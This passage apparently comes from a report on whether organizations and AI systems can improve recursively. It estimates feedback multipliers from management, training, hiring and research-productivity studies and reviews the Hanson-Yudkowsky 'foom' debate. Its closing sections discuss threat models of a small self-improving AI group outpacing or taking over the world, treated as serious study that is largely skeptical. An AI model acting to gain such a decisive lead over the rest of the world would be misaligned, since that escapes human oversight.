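The treated firms later improved in ways the consultants had not taught them. They adopted more marketing practices, such as regularly analyzing prices and markets. They also hired more consultants of their own, mostly local ones who gave practical advice on looms, fabrics and sales. The first improvements had led to others, so the multiplier was above zero.

Bloom and colleagues could not afford to collect full production records in 2017, so they estimated output per worker from the number of looms per employee. On this rough measure, the treated firms were about 35% ahead of the others in 2017, compared with a gain of about 17% in the first year. The economist Michela Giorcelli found almost the same pattern in Italian firms whose managers went on study trips to the United States in the 1950s under the Marshall Plan. After one year, these firms were 15%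 more productive than firms that had applied for the trips but not gone, and after ten years they were 31% more productive.

In both cases, the eventual gain was about twice the first year's. If the first year's gain led to all the later ones, and no further gains were still to come, the formula from the previous section, T = g/(1 − k), gives a k of about 0.5. That would be a substantial effect, but well below the k of 1 needed for runaway improvement.

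This estimate of k could be too high or too low. In India, some of the later gain came from managers copying the new practices into the firm's other plants, which spread an old improvement rather than producing a new one. The later gain was also measured in output per worker, which can rise because a firm buys more looms, while the first-year figure took account of all inputs. The sample of 17 firms was too small to rule out that the gain had stayed constant since the first year, in which case k would be close to zero. On the other hand, there may have been more gains to come. If each round takes most of a decade, there was time for only one round after the first, and a second gain as large as the first would mean a k of about 1.

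The plants' later use of the management practices makes the high figure hard to believe. If better management made further improvement easier, at least some of the plants that had the full program should have used more of the 38 practices in 2017 than in 2011, but all of them used fewer. Across all the plants in the study, managers dropped about three practices for every one they added.

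## How much can hiring and training gain while human minds stay the same?

An organization that has improved its management can still try to hire and train better people, but however carefully it does so, human brains stay the same. If its ability to improve depends on how well its members think, this may be why its gains don't keep accelerating.

Yudkowsky (2008) gave an early version of this argument in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He granted that people improve themselves to some extent by learning and practicing, and that new discoveries make further discoveries easier. But he argued that the brain is the source of all these discoveries, and "our brains today are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago". A hospital can't give its doctors the larger brains, faster brains or better designs for minds that, according to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion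 Microeconomics*, thinking would have to produce to feed back on itself.

The usual reply is that people don't think with their brains alone. In a *New Yorker* essay quoted on the website of the Choe Lab (2021), a brain research group, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang pointed to cognitive tools such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates. People are no more intelligent than they used to be, but they have more of these tools, which help them invent better ones. Chiang concluded that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of civilization.

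Readers of the blog Overcoming Bias made similar objections when Yudkowsky repeated his argument there in 2008. One wrote that humans immerse their brains in culture and then add machinery, so anyone who looks only at the neurons misses the part that has been changing. Another pointed out that brains rewire themselves, as when blind people who read Braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the rules for learning were constant, and that the connections could change freely.

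The reply shows that the same brains can support very different levels of ability. A bookkeeper with a ledger catches errors that no merchant could find from memory. But the reply doesn't show that the gains accelerate. The ledger remains useful when a bookkeeper retires, but the next bookkeeper has to learn to use it from the beginning.

### Choosing better people

Suppose that ability follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that a firm can measure it perfectly. About two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean. If the firm hires only from the top share p of the population, its members' average ability, in standard deviations above the mean, is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by p. For the top 10%, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and the curve's height there is 0.175, so the average is 1.75.

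| Whom the firm hires | Applicants needed for 100 posts | Average ability (standard deviations above the mean) | Average output, if each standard deviation doubles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Top 10% | 1,000 | 1.75 | 2.8 |
| Top 1% | 10,000 | 2.67 | 5.1 |
| Top 0.1% | 100,000 | 3.37 | 8.3 |
| Top 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 3.96 | 12.4 |

Each tenfold rise in selectivity adds less ability than the one before. Going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds 0.9 standard deviations, going to the top 0.1% adds another 0.7, and going to the top 0.01% adds 0.6. Selection also has a limit, because the most able of eight billion people would be only a little more than six standard deviations above the mean.

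The last column covers the case where output is much more uneven than ability. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) cites Lotka's 1926 observation that 6% of physicists produced more than half of all papers. If each standard deviation of ability doubles a person's output, each step up in selectivity adds more output than the one before. The percentage gain still shrinks, from about 80% for the step to the top 1% to about 60% and then 50% for the next two steps.

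No real firm can measure ability perfectly. If its judgment of applicants has a correlation of 0.5 with their ability, it gets half the gain that perfect measurement would give, so hiring what looks like the top 1% brings in people who are 1.33 standard deviations above the mean. Such a firm may gain more by improving its tests than by finding more applicants. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.65 adds 0.4 standard deviations, slightly more than it would get from ten times as many applicants. Improving the tests is C activity in Engelbart's sense, because it improves how the firm improves its staff. It could even be recursive, if better interviewers are better at hiring interviewers. But the gain is limited, because even a perfect test would only double the original 1.33 standard deviations.

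Selection also gives a one-off gain. Once a firm has filled all its posts from the top 1%, hiring from the top 1% again next year only maintains the quality of its staff. Other employers lose the people it hires.

### When good hires attract good hires

Hiring could reinforce itself if able people prefer to work with able people, because each good hire would then improve the next group of applicants. Agrawal and colleagues looked for this effect in 140 evolutionary biology departments at American and Canadian universities between 1980 and 2008. They measured output in papers weighted by citations, and defined stars as scientists whose earlier work put them in the top 10%. Stars produced about six times as much as other scientists. During the period, 106 departments recruited a star. The researchers compared output in these departments before and after their first star arrived with output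 in departments that had not yet hired one.

After a star arrived, output per scientist in the department rose by about 46%, not counting the star's own work. Scientists already there did not produce more on average. The roughly 9% who worked on topics related to the star's nearly doubled their output, but the output of the rest may have fallen. Most of the gain came from later recruits, whose publication records were about 64% stronger than those of earlier recruits. The increase lasted throughout the data, which cover eight years after the star's arrival.

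These figures give a rough multiplier for the department. A star produces about 15 citation-weighted papers a year, and the rest of the department gained about 22. If the star's output is the first gain, g, and the total gain, T, is 37, the formula T = g/(1 − k) gives a k of about 0.6. When Agrawal and colleagues allowed each department its own trend over time, the gain in the rest of the department fell to about 22%, or 10 papers, which gives a k of about 0.4. The loop is fairly strong in both cases, but it dies out because k is below 1.

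One reason is that departments have a limited number of posts. In the model Agrawal and colleagues use, a star's reputation attracts better applicants but does not create more jobs, and each additional recruit from the same pool is weaker than the last. Departments did not grow noticeably faster after a star arrived. A star also changes little in a leading department, which already attracts good applicants. The estimates imply that output rose by about 76% in departments outside the top 25 and not at all in the top 25, although the quality of recruits seems to have improved there too.

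The recruits were mostly experienced scientists from other universities, so one department's gain was largely another's loss. Agrawal and colleagues lean toward this reading, which means the multiplier is much lower for the whole field than for a single department, perhaps close to zero. If the loop had run away in individual departments, the best ones should have taken a growing share of the field's output. But an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science* (2013), found that the share of citation-weighted papers from the top 20% of departments fell from about 75% to 60% between 1980 and 2000, even though the top individuals' share rose.

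Stars may also choose departments that are already improving, or a large donation may pay for both the star and the later recruits. But departments showed no improvement in the years before a star arrived, and developmental biology departments at the same universities did not improve afterward, as they probably would have if the whole university had become richer. Agrawal and colleagues still describe their results as only suggestive.

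The loop seems to run in reverse too. The estimates imply that when a star left, the remaining scientists' output fell by about 17% and the quality of later recruits by about 45%. The economist Fabian Waldinger found something similar in German universities after the Nazi government dismissed many leading scientists. The colleagues who stayed did not become less productive, but the departments' output fell sharply because the departments could no longer attract successful scientists.

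### Training Within Industry

Training makes existing members more capable, so one organization can gain without another losing. The largest long-run study of training covers Training Within Industry, a US government program that offered free management training to firms with war contracts between 1940 and 1945. In *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021) used financial reports from 1935 to 1955 to follow the 11,575 firms that applied, which had about 1,000 employees on average. The program ran short of instructors, so only 6,056 firms received any training.

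The program had three courses. Job Instructions taught supervisors how to train new workers, Job Relations how to lead and motivate people, and Job Methods how to improve the way a job was done. Each course had five two-hour meetings for groups of up to ten. About 1.75 million people took at least one course, or nearly 300 per trained firm.

Which firms received training depended largely on chance. Each instructor could teach only one course and usually volunteered for a short time in one small district, so a firm might miss a course because nobody in its district could teach it that year. Before the training, the trained and untrained firms had similar characteristics and the same trends in sales, productivity and profitability. This makes the comparison close to an experiment, with far more firms than the 17 in the Indian experiment.

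To separate the effects of the courses, Bianchi and Giorcelli first compared firms that took just one with firms that took none. Within a year, the trained firms' sales were 5.3% higher than the untrained firms'. The gap grew to 21.7% in the eighth year and shrank to 16% in the tenth. The productivity gap grew from 6% to 27% over the ten years. About 90% of trained firms survived the decade, compared with 64% of untrained ones. Each course provided ten hours of teaching per person. The direct cost to the government was about $88 per trainee in 2020 dollars, though the firms also paid for the time their supervisors spent on the training.

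Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reproduced the study's main results in a comment for the Institute for Replication and found that they held up with different samples and statistical methods. They used the data that Bianchi and Giorcelli provided, so they checked the calculations but not the wartime records.

If the first year's 6% productivity gain caused the whole later rise to 27%, k is about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the Indian and Italian firms. That is probably too high, because part of the later gain may have been the first improvement still spreading, as in India. The program encouraged supervisors to pass on what they had learned to the rest of the firm. The sales gap was also shrinking by the end. Even at face value, the productivity figures mean that trained firms pulled ahead by about 2% a year on average, which is a large gain but far from runaway growth.

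Some results suggest that one improvement led to another. Firms that took Job Methods together with another course introduced 6.8% more product lines than firms that took it alone. Firms that combined Job Relations with another course had 9.6% fewer strikes than firms that took only Job Relations. Combining Job Instructions with another course brought no further gain, and it was the only course that did not raise the return on assets, even though it seems the most recursive because it trained people to train others. Much of what firms took from Job Instructions was standard procedures, safety and machine maintenance, which help a factory run well but don't obviously help it find the next improvement.

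Some of the gains came through people who had taken no course. The trained firms' suppliers and customers became more productive and adopted the same practices, and the trained firms later found better suppliers and customers. Bianchi and Giorcelli saw no such effect on nearby war contractors that had not applied. Training can also benefit untrained people inside a single organization. Espinosa and Stanton (2022) found in *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations* that training workers raised their bosses' output too, because the workers asked them for help less often. Counting only the trainees' own output therefore underestimates the return on training.

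### When skills leave with people

Suppose a hospital's training adds 2% of its original output every year, but each year the hospital also loses 20% of the accumulated gain because trained people leave or forget. After one year, output is 2% above its original level. In the second year the hospital loses 0.4 points of that gain and adds another 2, which brings the gain to 3.6%. The gain reaches 6.7% after five years and 8.9% after ten. At 10%, the hospital would lose 2 points a year, as much as it adds, so the gain never exceeds 10% even though the training continues.

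The ceiling is the yearly addition divided by the share lost each year. Halving the losses or doubling the amount of training would raise it from 10% to 20%. A hospital that struggles to keep its nurses may therefore gain as much from better pay or shifts as from a second training program.

Now suppose that skilled staff also teach better, so that each point of accumulated gain adds another 0.1 points of training a year. The ceiling rises to 2/(0.2 − 0.1), or 20%. This is the chain reaction with a k of 0.5, because better teaching replaces half of what the hospital loses each year. The gain would run away only if better teaching replaced more than the hospital lost. Turnover therefore makes runaway growth harder to reach, as well as wasting some of the training.

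The 6% rise in productivity from Training Within Industry grew over the next ten years. If the skills had existed only in the supervisors' heads, a 20% yearly loss would have shrunk it to 0.6%. Firms lost between 4% and 73% of their top executives in the years after the program, but the gains in sales and productivity were only slightly smaller in the firms that lost the most. Much of the training must have passed into the firms' procedures, records and pay schemes, or to people the original trainees had taught.

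The Indian plants, by contrast, often dropped practices when a new manager arrived. Bianchi and Giorcelli suggest that the American firms were growing after the war and could teach the methods to their many new managers, or promote people who already knew them. Numbers may matter too, since a firm with hundreds of trained supervisors can lose dozens and still have plenty who remember the methods, while an Indian plant might have had just one manager. Even a firm that keeps its methods has to teach them to every newcomer, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system with its skills intact.

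### A limit on the level or on the rate?

No firm can hire anyone more able than the most able people alive, and the returns to selectivity shrink long before a firm reaches that limit. But a small research institute that selects hard enough can already have a staff with an average IQ of 140. On the usual scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, the same as the average of the top 1%. On Overcoming Bias, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether people who changed the genes that build their brains would be improving themselves recursively. He replied that this would be slow, partly because the children would take 18 years to grow up, but that a generation with an average IQ of 140 could change society almost inconceivably.

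Some institutes and firms probably come close, and they have not shown runaway improvement. This suggests that a large one-time rise in the ability of its members is not enough to make an organization's gains accelerate. It does not refute Yudkowsky's remark, which is about a whole society, where an organization's suppliers, customers and rivals would all be more able too.

There is little evidence that fixed brains limit the level an organization as a whole can eventually reach. Tools and routines can keep raising what the same people can do, even if more and more slowly. Fixed brains have a clearer effect on how fast the organization improves. Better tools can still increase its research effort, so the feedback share θ is above zero, but people have to understand the results, decide what to do and persuade their colleagues. If that takes a fifth of the time in each round of improvement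 and people can't do it any faster, even perfect tools for everything else would make the rounds only five times as fast. After that, growth could accelerate only if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

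## Does research spending pay for ever more research?

Research produces many of the tools that let people do more. A firm that sells the results can spend part of the income on further research. If each round paid for a larger next round, the firm's gains would keep compounding even if nobody there became more intelligent.

Suppose a hearing aid company always spends 5% of its sales on research. It spends an extra $10 million developing a better microphone, which adds $40 million a year to its sales until rivals match it five years later. Five percent of the extra sales is $2 million a year, or $10 million over five years. Each dollar of research has paid for one more dollar of research, so k, counted in dollars, is 1.

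Small changes can push k below that. If the microphone is harder to improve the next time, and the same $10 million adds only $30 million a year, k is 0.75. If rivals also catch up after three years instead of five, k is 0.45. Microphone engineers may be scarce, so some of the money would only raise their pay. If their pay rises by a quarter, the $4.5 million that comes back buys as much work as $3.6 million did before, and k is 0.36. And once most people who need hearing aids own good ones, a better microphone brings in few new customers.

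The company could put more than 5% of its sales back into research, but it has reason to do so only while it expects the next project to return about as much as the last. So the loop depends mainly on whether research gets harder, which economists have measured in some detail.

### How economists measure research productivity

Research productivity is the growth obtained per unit of research effort. To measure the effort, Bloom and colleagues, whose paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find appeared in its final form in 2020, divided research spending by the yearly earnings of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired. (Nicholas Bloom also worked on the Indian weaving experiment, with a different team.)

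This method counts money spent on equipment as if it had gone to people, so any benefit from better equipment shows up as higher research productivity. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this research, explains that many growth models rely on such improvements to keep growth steady without more researchers. Better instruments do not seem to have been enough. Research effort in the US economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed a little, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

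The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Maintaining that rate in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year.

That is a faster fall than in the whole economy, but chips also improve much faster, so the fall alone does not make them a poor candidate for runaway gains. Whether a loop can run away depends on how much harder research gets with each doubling of the thing being improved, which the exponent β in the idea production function measures. The last column of the table shows how much research effort must grow during one doubling to keep the growth rate from falling.

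| What research improves | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Research effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Sales of listed firms | 11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Productivity of the US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Wheat yields | 3.3% | 3.7 | 13 times |
| Corn yields | 6.2% | 4.5 | 23 times |

A loop speeds up only if each doubling multiplies research effort by more than the factor in the last column. For chips, a 15% increase would be enough. For corn, a doubling of yields would have to produce more than 23 times as much research, and funding on that scale seems unlikely.

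Research doesn't always get harder. The productivity of cotton research rose by 1.3% a year between 1969 and 2009, by the broader of two counts of that research. In two categories of cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields new ideas may become easier to find at first and harder later.

### Firms that did more research and grew more slowly

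A firm can move on to something new when one line of research stops yielding results, so research productivity can fall for chips or corn without falling in the firms that work on them. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied American listed companies that reported research spending between 1980 and 2015. They compared each firm's research effort with its growth in sales, stock-market value, workforce or sales per worker, averaged over each decade.

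Among 469 firms whose sales could be followed across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, or nearly 7% a year. Much of the money for this presumably came from sales. But the firms' research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2. Together, these figures imply that their sales were growing only about 40% as fast at the end as at the beginning.

Research productivity rose in 22% of the 1,712 firms that Bloom and colleagues could follow for only two decades, and it stayed roughly constant in 3%.

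Bloom and colleagues consider these data weaker than their case studies. Listed companies that report research spending are mostly large manufacturers. Their sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research, and the results depend heavily on how output is measured. For firms followed over four decades, research productivity fell by a factor of 40 if output is sales, but only 3.5 if it is sales per worker. Bloom and colleagues also left out any decade in which a firm's sales shrank, because they reasoned that innovation doesn't cause shrinkage. When they included those cases and counted every growth rate below 1% as 1%, the three-decade fall in research productivity was 7.9-fold instead of 9.2-fold.

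Following the same firms for decades may also distort the results, because a company that has just listed its shares often grows fast from a small base and then slows as it fills its market. That would look like falling research productivity even if its researchers found ideas as easily as before. What's New Under the Sun describes the firm data as unconvincing alone but more convincing alongside the case studies. It also reports that Boeing and Hünermund repeated the analysis in 2020 and found a similar fall in research productivity in Germany and a much steeper one in China.

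### Does the answer depend on what counts as an idea?

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), Guzey, Rischel and colleagues objected that the conclusion follows from how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, which is anything that raises output by a fixed percentage. If an idea is instead anything that adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity in chipmaking has risen about 64,000-fold since 1971, because each doubling now adds far more transistors than it did then.

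In their reply, Bloom and colleagues agreed that ideas have no natural unit and said they were studying exponential growth. Whether gains run away also depends on percentage growth.

Guzey and colleagues also doubt the count of chip researchers. Bloom and colleagues' own narrower count, which tries to exclude research unrelated to semiconductors, gives an 8-fold rise instead of 18-fold. Dividing research spending by wages may also miss changes in talent, because pay varies much less than ability does. In 1976, Hewlett-Packard paid Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, $25,000 a year, only about a fifth more than the average male college graduate earned. If people like him left chips for software, part of the 18-fold rise only replaced the talent they took with them. Even so, Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed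 constant.

They also complain that productivity statistics miss much of what innovation does for people. In their example, Google might earn $5 a month by showing ads to a user who gets $500 worth of use out of its search engine. They treat this as a measurement problem, but it also weakens the loop, because only the $5 can pay for Google's next round of research.

### From research to ideas, and from ideas to growth

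Growth per researcher combines two steps: research has to produce ideas, and the ideas have to produce growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) measured the steps separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They treated patents as the ideas and matched them to Census Bureau records of US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

They found that neither step, from research to patents or from patents to growth, had weakened. For each inflation-adjusted dollar of research, firms obtained about 1.5 times as many patents in the mid-2010s as in the late 1970s. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, it obtained about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more at the end. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster between 2012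 and 2017.

However, the growth that patenting firms have in common, after allowing for each firm's own patents, size and age, rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its late-1970s level. Fort and colleagues can't say why, but they suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because the largest firms have become better at keeping rivals away from theirs. If so, the feedback that runs through other firms has weakened, and it can matter more than a firm's feedback to itself.

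Fort and colleagues disagree with Bloom and colleagues partly because they studied different firms. When Fort and colleagues looked only at listed companies, they also found fewer patents per research dollar at the end of the period than at the beginning. But manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, and listed companies' share fell too, so studies limited to either group miss a growing share of research.

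The rest comes largely from what each team counts. A firm that holds 100 patents and obtains 10 a year is adding 10% to its stock. When it holds 200, the same 10 patents add only 5%, so each researcher adds half as much in percentage terms while obtaining as many patents as before. Ideas, counted as patents, may therefore be no harder to find even as exponential growth gets harder to sustain. Fort and colleagues make a similar point to explain why rising research spending has not led to ever faster growth.

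These results weaken the claim that researchers are running out of ideas, but they give little support to the claim that research can pay for ever more of itself. In the latest figures, 10% more research goes with 4.8% more patents, and when the stock of patents grows by 4.8%, sales per worker rise by about 1.8%. A firm whose research budget followed its sales per worker would then spend about 1.8% more on research, which gives a k of about 0.18. The same calculation gives 0.03 at the start of the period, so k has risen but is still far below 1.

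This estimate is crude because it treats correlations as causes and leaves out the extra sales a firm makes by hiring more people, which could raise k considerably. Patents are also an imperfect record of ideas, since firms keep many inventions secret and may patent more trivial ones than they used to. However, the number of patents that later patents cited also rose relative to research spending, as did the number that broke with earlier technology and attracted imitators. If firms had been patenting more trivial inventions, the link between patents and growth should also have weakened.

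### Rivals and absorptive capacity

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The rising returns to R&D*, reached a similar conclusion about the returns to research but gave a different reason why growth didn't follow. In Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that the output gained from an extra dollar of research had risen sharply. But rivals' research had become more effective too, so each firm's results went out of date sooner. The hearing-aid company would be in this position if its microphones sold better than ever but kept their lead for three years instead of five.

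Results that leak to rivals lower the return on research, but a rival needs some expertise to use them. In their 1990 paper "Absorptive Capacity", the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Research therefore gives a firm new results and makes it better at using other people's. A drug company with its own immunologists will see sooner than one without them which university discovery is worth pursuing.

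Research can improve a firm's ability to absorb outside findings. This is recursive, because past research raises the value of later research, but it has a ceiling. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's new knowledge is the sum of its own findings and the share of outside findings it absorbs. Suppose a firm produces 10 units of knowledge a year and the rest of the world produces 100 that it could use. If it absorbs 20% of them, it gains 30 units in all, and if further research raises the share to 40%, it gains 50. The share can't exceed 100%, so the most it can gain this way is 110. After that, the firm can gain knowledge faster only if it or the rest of the world produces more.

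Absorptive capacity can also keep a lagging firm behind. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer recognize which new developments matter, and so may see no reason to start again. This helps explain why some firms lead for a long time. But it doesn't explain how a leader could leave every other firm behind, because leaders also depend on what everyone else discovers.

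### Chips that help to design chips

Chipmaking is the closest thing to a self-improving industry. In the early 1970s, engineers could lay out a chip's few thousand transistors by hand. Chips now have billions, and engineers need software running on earlier chips to place the transistors, check the wiring and simulate the result before a factory makes it. Better chips also bring in money for research, because nearly every industry buys them. Bloom and colleagues think this broad demand is why the industry kept adding researchers even as each one achieved less.

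Yet for four decades the number of transistors grew at a steady rate. Keeping that pace took about 7% more research effort each year, or roughly 15% more for each doubling of the transistor count. If better chips had caused all of that growth in research, k would have been exactly 1 throughout. More likely, part of it had other causes, such as a growing world economy and a larger supply of engineers. If half of it did, k was 0.5, and feedback raised the growth rate of transistors from about 17% a year to 35% without making growth accelerate. The trend doesn't show which value is right, but if k had been well above 1, the doublings would have come faster and faster.

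Research effort didn't grow faster, because chipmakers passed much of the gain on to their customers as cheaper transistors, so their sales grew far more slowly than their transistor counts. And better design software sped up only some of the engineers' work, since people still had to decide what to build and work out why a chip had failed. The β of 0.2 already includes the help engineers got from better computers, since better tools count toward research productivity. Without that help, each doubling would have needed even more people.

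Writing about runaway AI, Yudkowsky stressed that chip engineers' brains didn't speed up as chips improved, whereas the researchers in Solomonoff's toy model run on the computers they improve. The figures give this argument some support. Research rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while transistors per chip doubled about 20 times, so the returns, r, were about 5. A narrower count of researchers rose 8-fold, which puts r closer to 7. If research effort had doubled whenever the chips did, k would have been 5 or more.

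Skeptics point out that chips have helped to design chips for decades without an explosion. *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, argues more generally that self-improving systems already exist, science among them, and that bottlenecks and diminishing returns keep their progress linear or make it level off. Moore's law doesn't fit this well, since progress stayed exponential for four decades. But that happened only because the industry kept adding researchers, and computing power has since grown more slowly. The Soft Machines blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that falling research productivity must be a large part of the reason for the slowdown.

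The two sides could accept all these measurements and still disagree about which applies to AI. If AI research is like chip research, with an r of 5, growth accelerates as long as research effort rises more than a fifth as fast as capability. Programs that did half of the work might be enough, provided that more of them could make up for a shortage of laboratories and factories. If AI research is like the economy as a whole, with an r of about 0.3, growth would slow even if research effort doubled every time capability did.

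## Do organizations get better at improving?

Douglas Engelbart used the term "C activity" for the work of improving how an organization improves, and he built a laboratory around it. At the Stanford Research Institute in California, his team spent much of the 1960s making computer tools and using them to make better ones. The plan went back to his 1962 paper on "augmenting human intellect", which he defined, in a passage quoted in Nielsen's slides (2015), as making people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. The researchers' own work was such a problem, so they wrote it up, linked it and discussed it on the system they were building. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system in San Francisco to about a thousand computer professionals, who saw hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse shown in public.

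Forty years later, Robin Hanson used Engelbart's laboratory as a test of UberTool, his imaginary company that improves its tools in private until it can dominate most industries. Hanson thought tools improve one another fastest when the loop from one tool to the next and back has few steps and each step helps a lot. Computer tools fit this description unusually well. Engelbart saw this long before most people did, knew in detail what the tools would look like, and had a skilled team that worked on them for years. Hanson asked what odds one could reasonably have given such a team of taking over the world, though he noted that Engelbart never suggested it could.

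In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson (2008) answered that the team hadn't come close to displacing anyone. Its tools did not seem to make it radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubted that seeing modern software on a trip into the future would have helped the team much, since it would still have lacked the thousands of small insights that a large community of users supplies. He asked people who worry about a small group of AI systems improving itself why they expect another team to get far ahead of the rest of the world when one with the right idea and a long head start did not. The question applies to any organization.

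Hanson also thought such leads had become harder to keep. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry left much smaller gaps between the first to adopt them and everyone else. He thought this was mainly because information now leaks more easily between competitors.

The laboratory is weaker evidence than Hanson's question suggests. Nobody measured how fast the team improved its tools, so his remark about its productivity is an impression. The team also depended on sponsors, and when other approaches to computing became popular in the early 1970s and the money dried up, the tools brought in no income that could replace it. Better tools therefore didn't fund more research, whether or not they were helping the team build still better ones. This makes the case a poor test of whether better tools lead to still better tools, but a fair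 test of whether an organization can sustain itself by that process alone.

### Work that the tools didn't reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, in a reply reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, that Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of thinking. He said people notice the visible steps, such as typing a sentence or moving a paragraph, but overlook the processing in the brain that comes up with a good sentence or argument.

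Suppose Engelbart expected a writer to become 20% more productive by giving up the typewriter. He would be right if struggling with the typewriter took up a sixth of the writer's time, because the writer could then do a full day's work in the other five sixths. But if he had overestimated that share by a factor of ten, the typewriter would take up only a sixtieth of the time, and the gain would be a little under 2%. The error matters most for the design of new tools, which is largely the hidden kind of work, because typing faster does not give a writer better ideas for word processors.

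Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that a large gain would not settle the matter, because the question was how much of any gain went into making the next one. An optimizing compiler, for example, might make itself 50% faster, but it could do so only once.

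The factor of ten is an assumption, and neither side offered a measurement. Yudkowsky also admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper when he concluded that Engelbart had underestimated the hidden work. Engelbart's 1962 definition gives some reason to doubt that conclusion, because it describes a way of working in which "hunches, cut-and-try, intangibles, and the human 'feel for a situation'" exist alongside the electronic aids. But the aids can exist alongside hunches without speeding them up, so Yudkowsky may have been right about what Engelbart's tools could do even if he was wrong about what Engelbart believed.

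A more serious problem for the argument is that computers do more than replace the typewriter. Yudkowsky granted that they make people far more productive at some tasks, such as difficult integrals, and chip designers now leave to software much of what engineers used to work out in their heads. The share of work that tools can't help with has shrunk a great deal in chip design, so the argument is weaker there than in writing. It still has some force, because the work that people still have to do limits how fast the whole team can go.

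Yudkowsky's other explanation was that Engelbart had designed for people like himself, and nobody else was like him. The team expected users to learn a one-handed keyboard on which they pressed several keys at once, and hardly anyone ever did. Yudkowsky contrasted Engelbart's careful designs with the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista. Forty-three people had a say in that menu, and after arguing for more than a year they produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive design. They had far better computers than Engelbart's team but no quick way to agree, and a tool that lets each person draft more proposals may even make agreement slower.

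### Progress that comes from outside

Even a very effective tool may do little for the group that owns it, because every group gets most of its progress from other people. A software company relies on others to invent and improve its processors, programming languages and networks. In Yudkowsky's example, a group makes 1% of the progress it uses. If it becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by 0.5%. He compared this to a pile of uranium in which only 1% of the atoms can take part in the chain reaction. A loop with a multiplier, k, of 2 across a whole field would have a k of about 0.02 inside such a group.

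How much a group's productivity gain matters depends on its share of the field's progress. Suppose a field improves by 10% a year, and one group becomes 50% more productive, keeps the extra progress to itself, and still receives everyone else's.

| Share of the field's progress that the group makes | The group's yearly improvement | Its lead after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.05% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
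| 50% | 12.5% | 57% |
| 100% | 15% | 143% |

Twenty years of perfect secrecy would give a group with a 1% share a lead too small to detect. Yudkowsky thought that corporations and universities routinely put obstacles in their scientists' way that reduce their potential by more than 10%, so removing a few of these would achieve far more than secrecy. With a share of half, the same private gain is worth having, but the lead still grows at a steady rate. It would accelerate only if the extra progress made the group even better at making progress.

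The 1% was an illustration. For Engelbart's laboratory, it is probably too low within interactive computing, where his team was responsible for a large part of what was new in 1968. It is probably about right if one also counts the computers the team needed, which other people designed and manufactured. Improvements in those computers over the next decades did far more for the laboratory's vision than any one laboratory could have done. A group can make nearly all the progress in a narrow specialty, but such a specialty rarely contains everything the group needs to go faster.

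Keeping a tool secret also means giving up the revenue from selling it. A company whose tool makes people 10% more productive can reserve it for its own thousand employees or sell it to a million people elsewhere. Most companies earn more by selling, which also spreads the improvement across the field, where others can use it to invent things that benefit the company in turn.

One reader of the debate objected that UberTool had pretty much happened, since Google, the internet and the world's other computers help people think and do more, including design better computers. The reader argued that Hanson and Yudkowsky had looked for the explosion inside one team when it was happening across civilization. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wrote that Engelbart's mouse did take over the world, but as a slow, broad cascade that blended into ordinary economic growth. He wanted to reserve "foom", the debate's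 term for a runaway AI, for things that move fast relative to the observer.

The objection explains where Engelbart's gains went, but it gives less reason to think they accelerated. Even in chipmaking, where the improvement loop spanned an entire industry, growth stayed steady.

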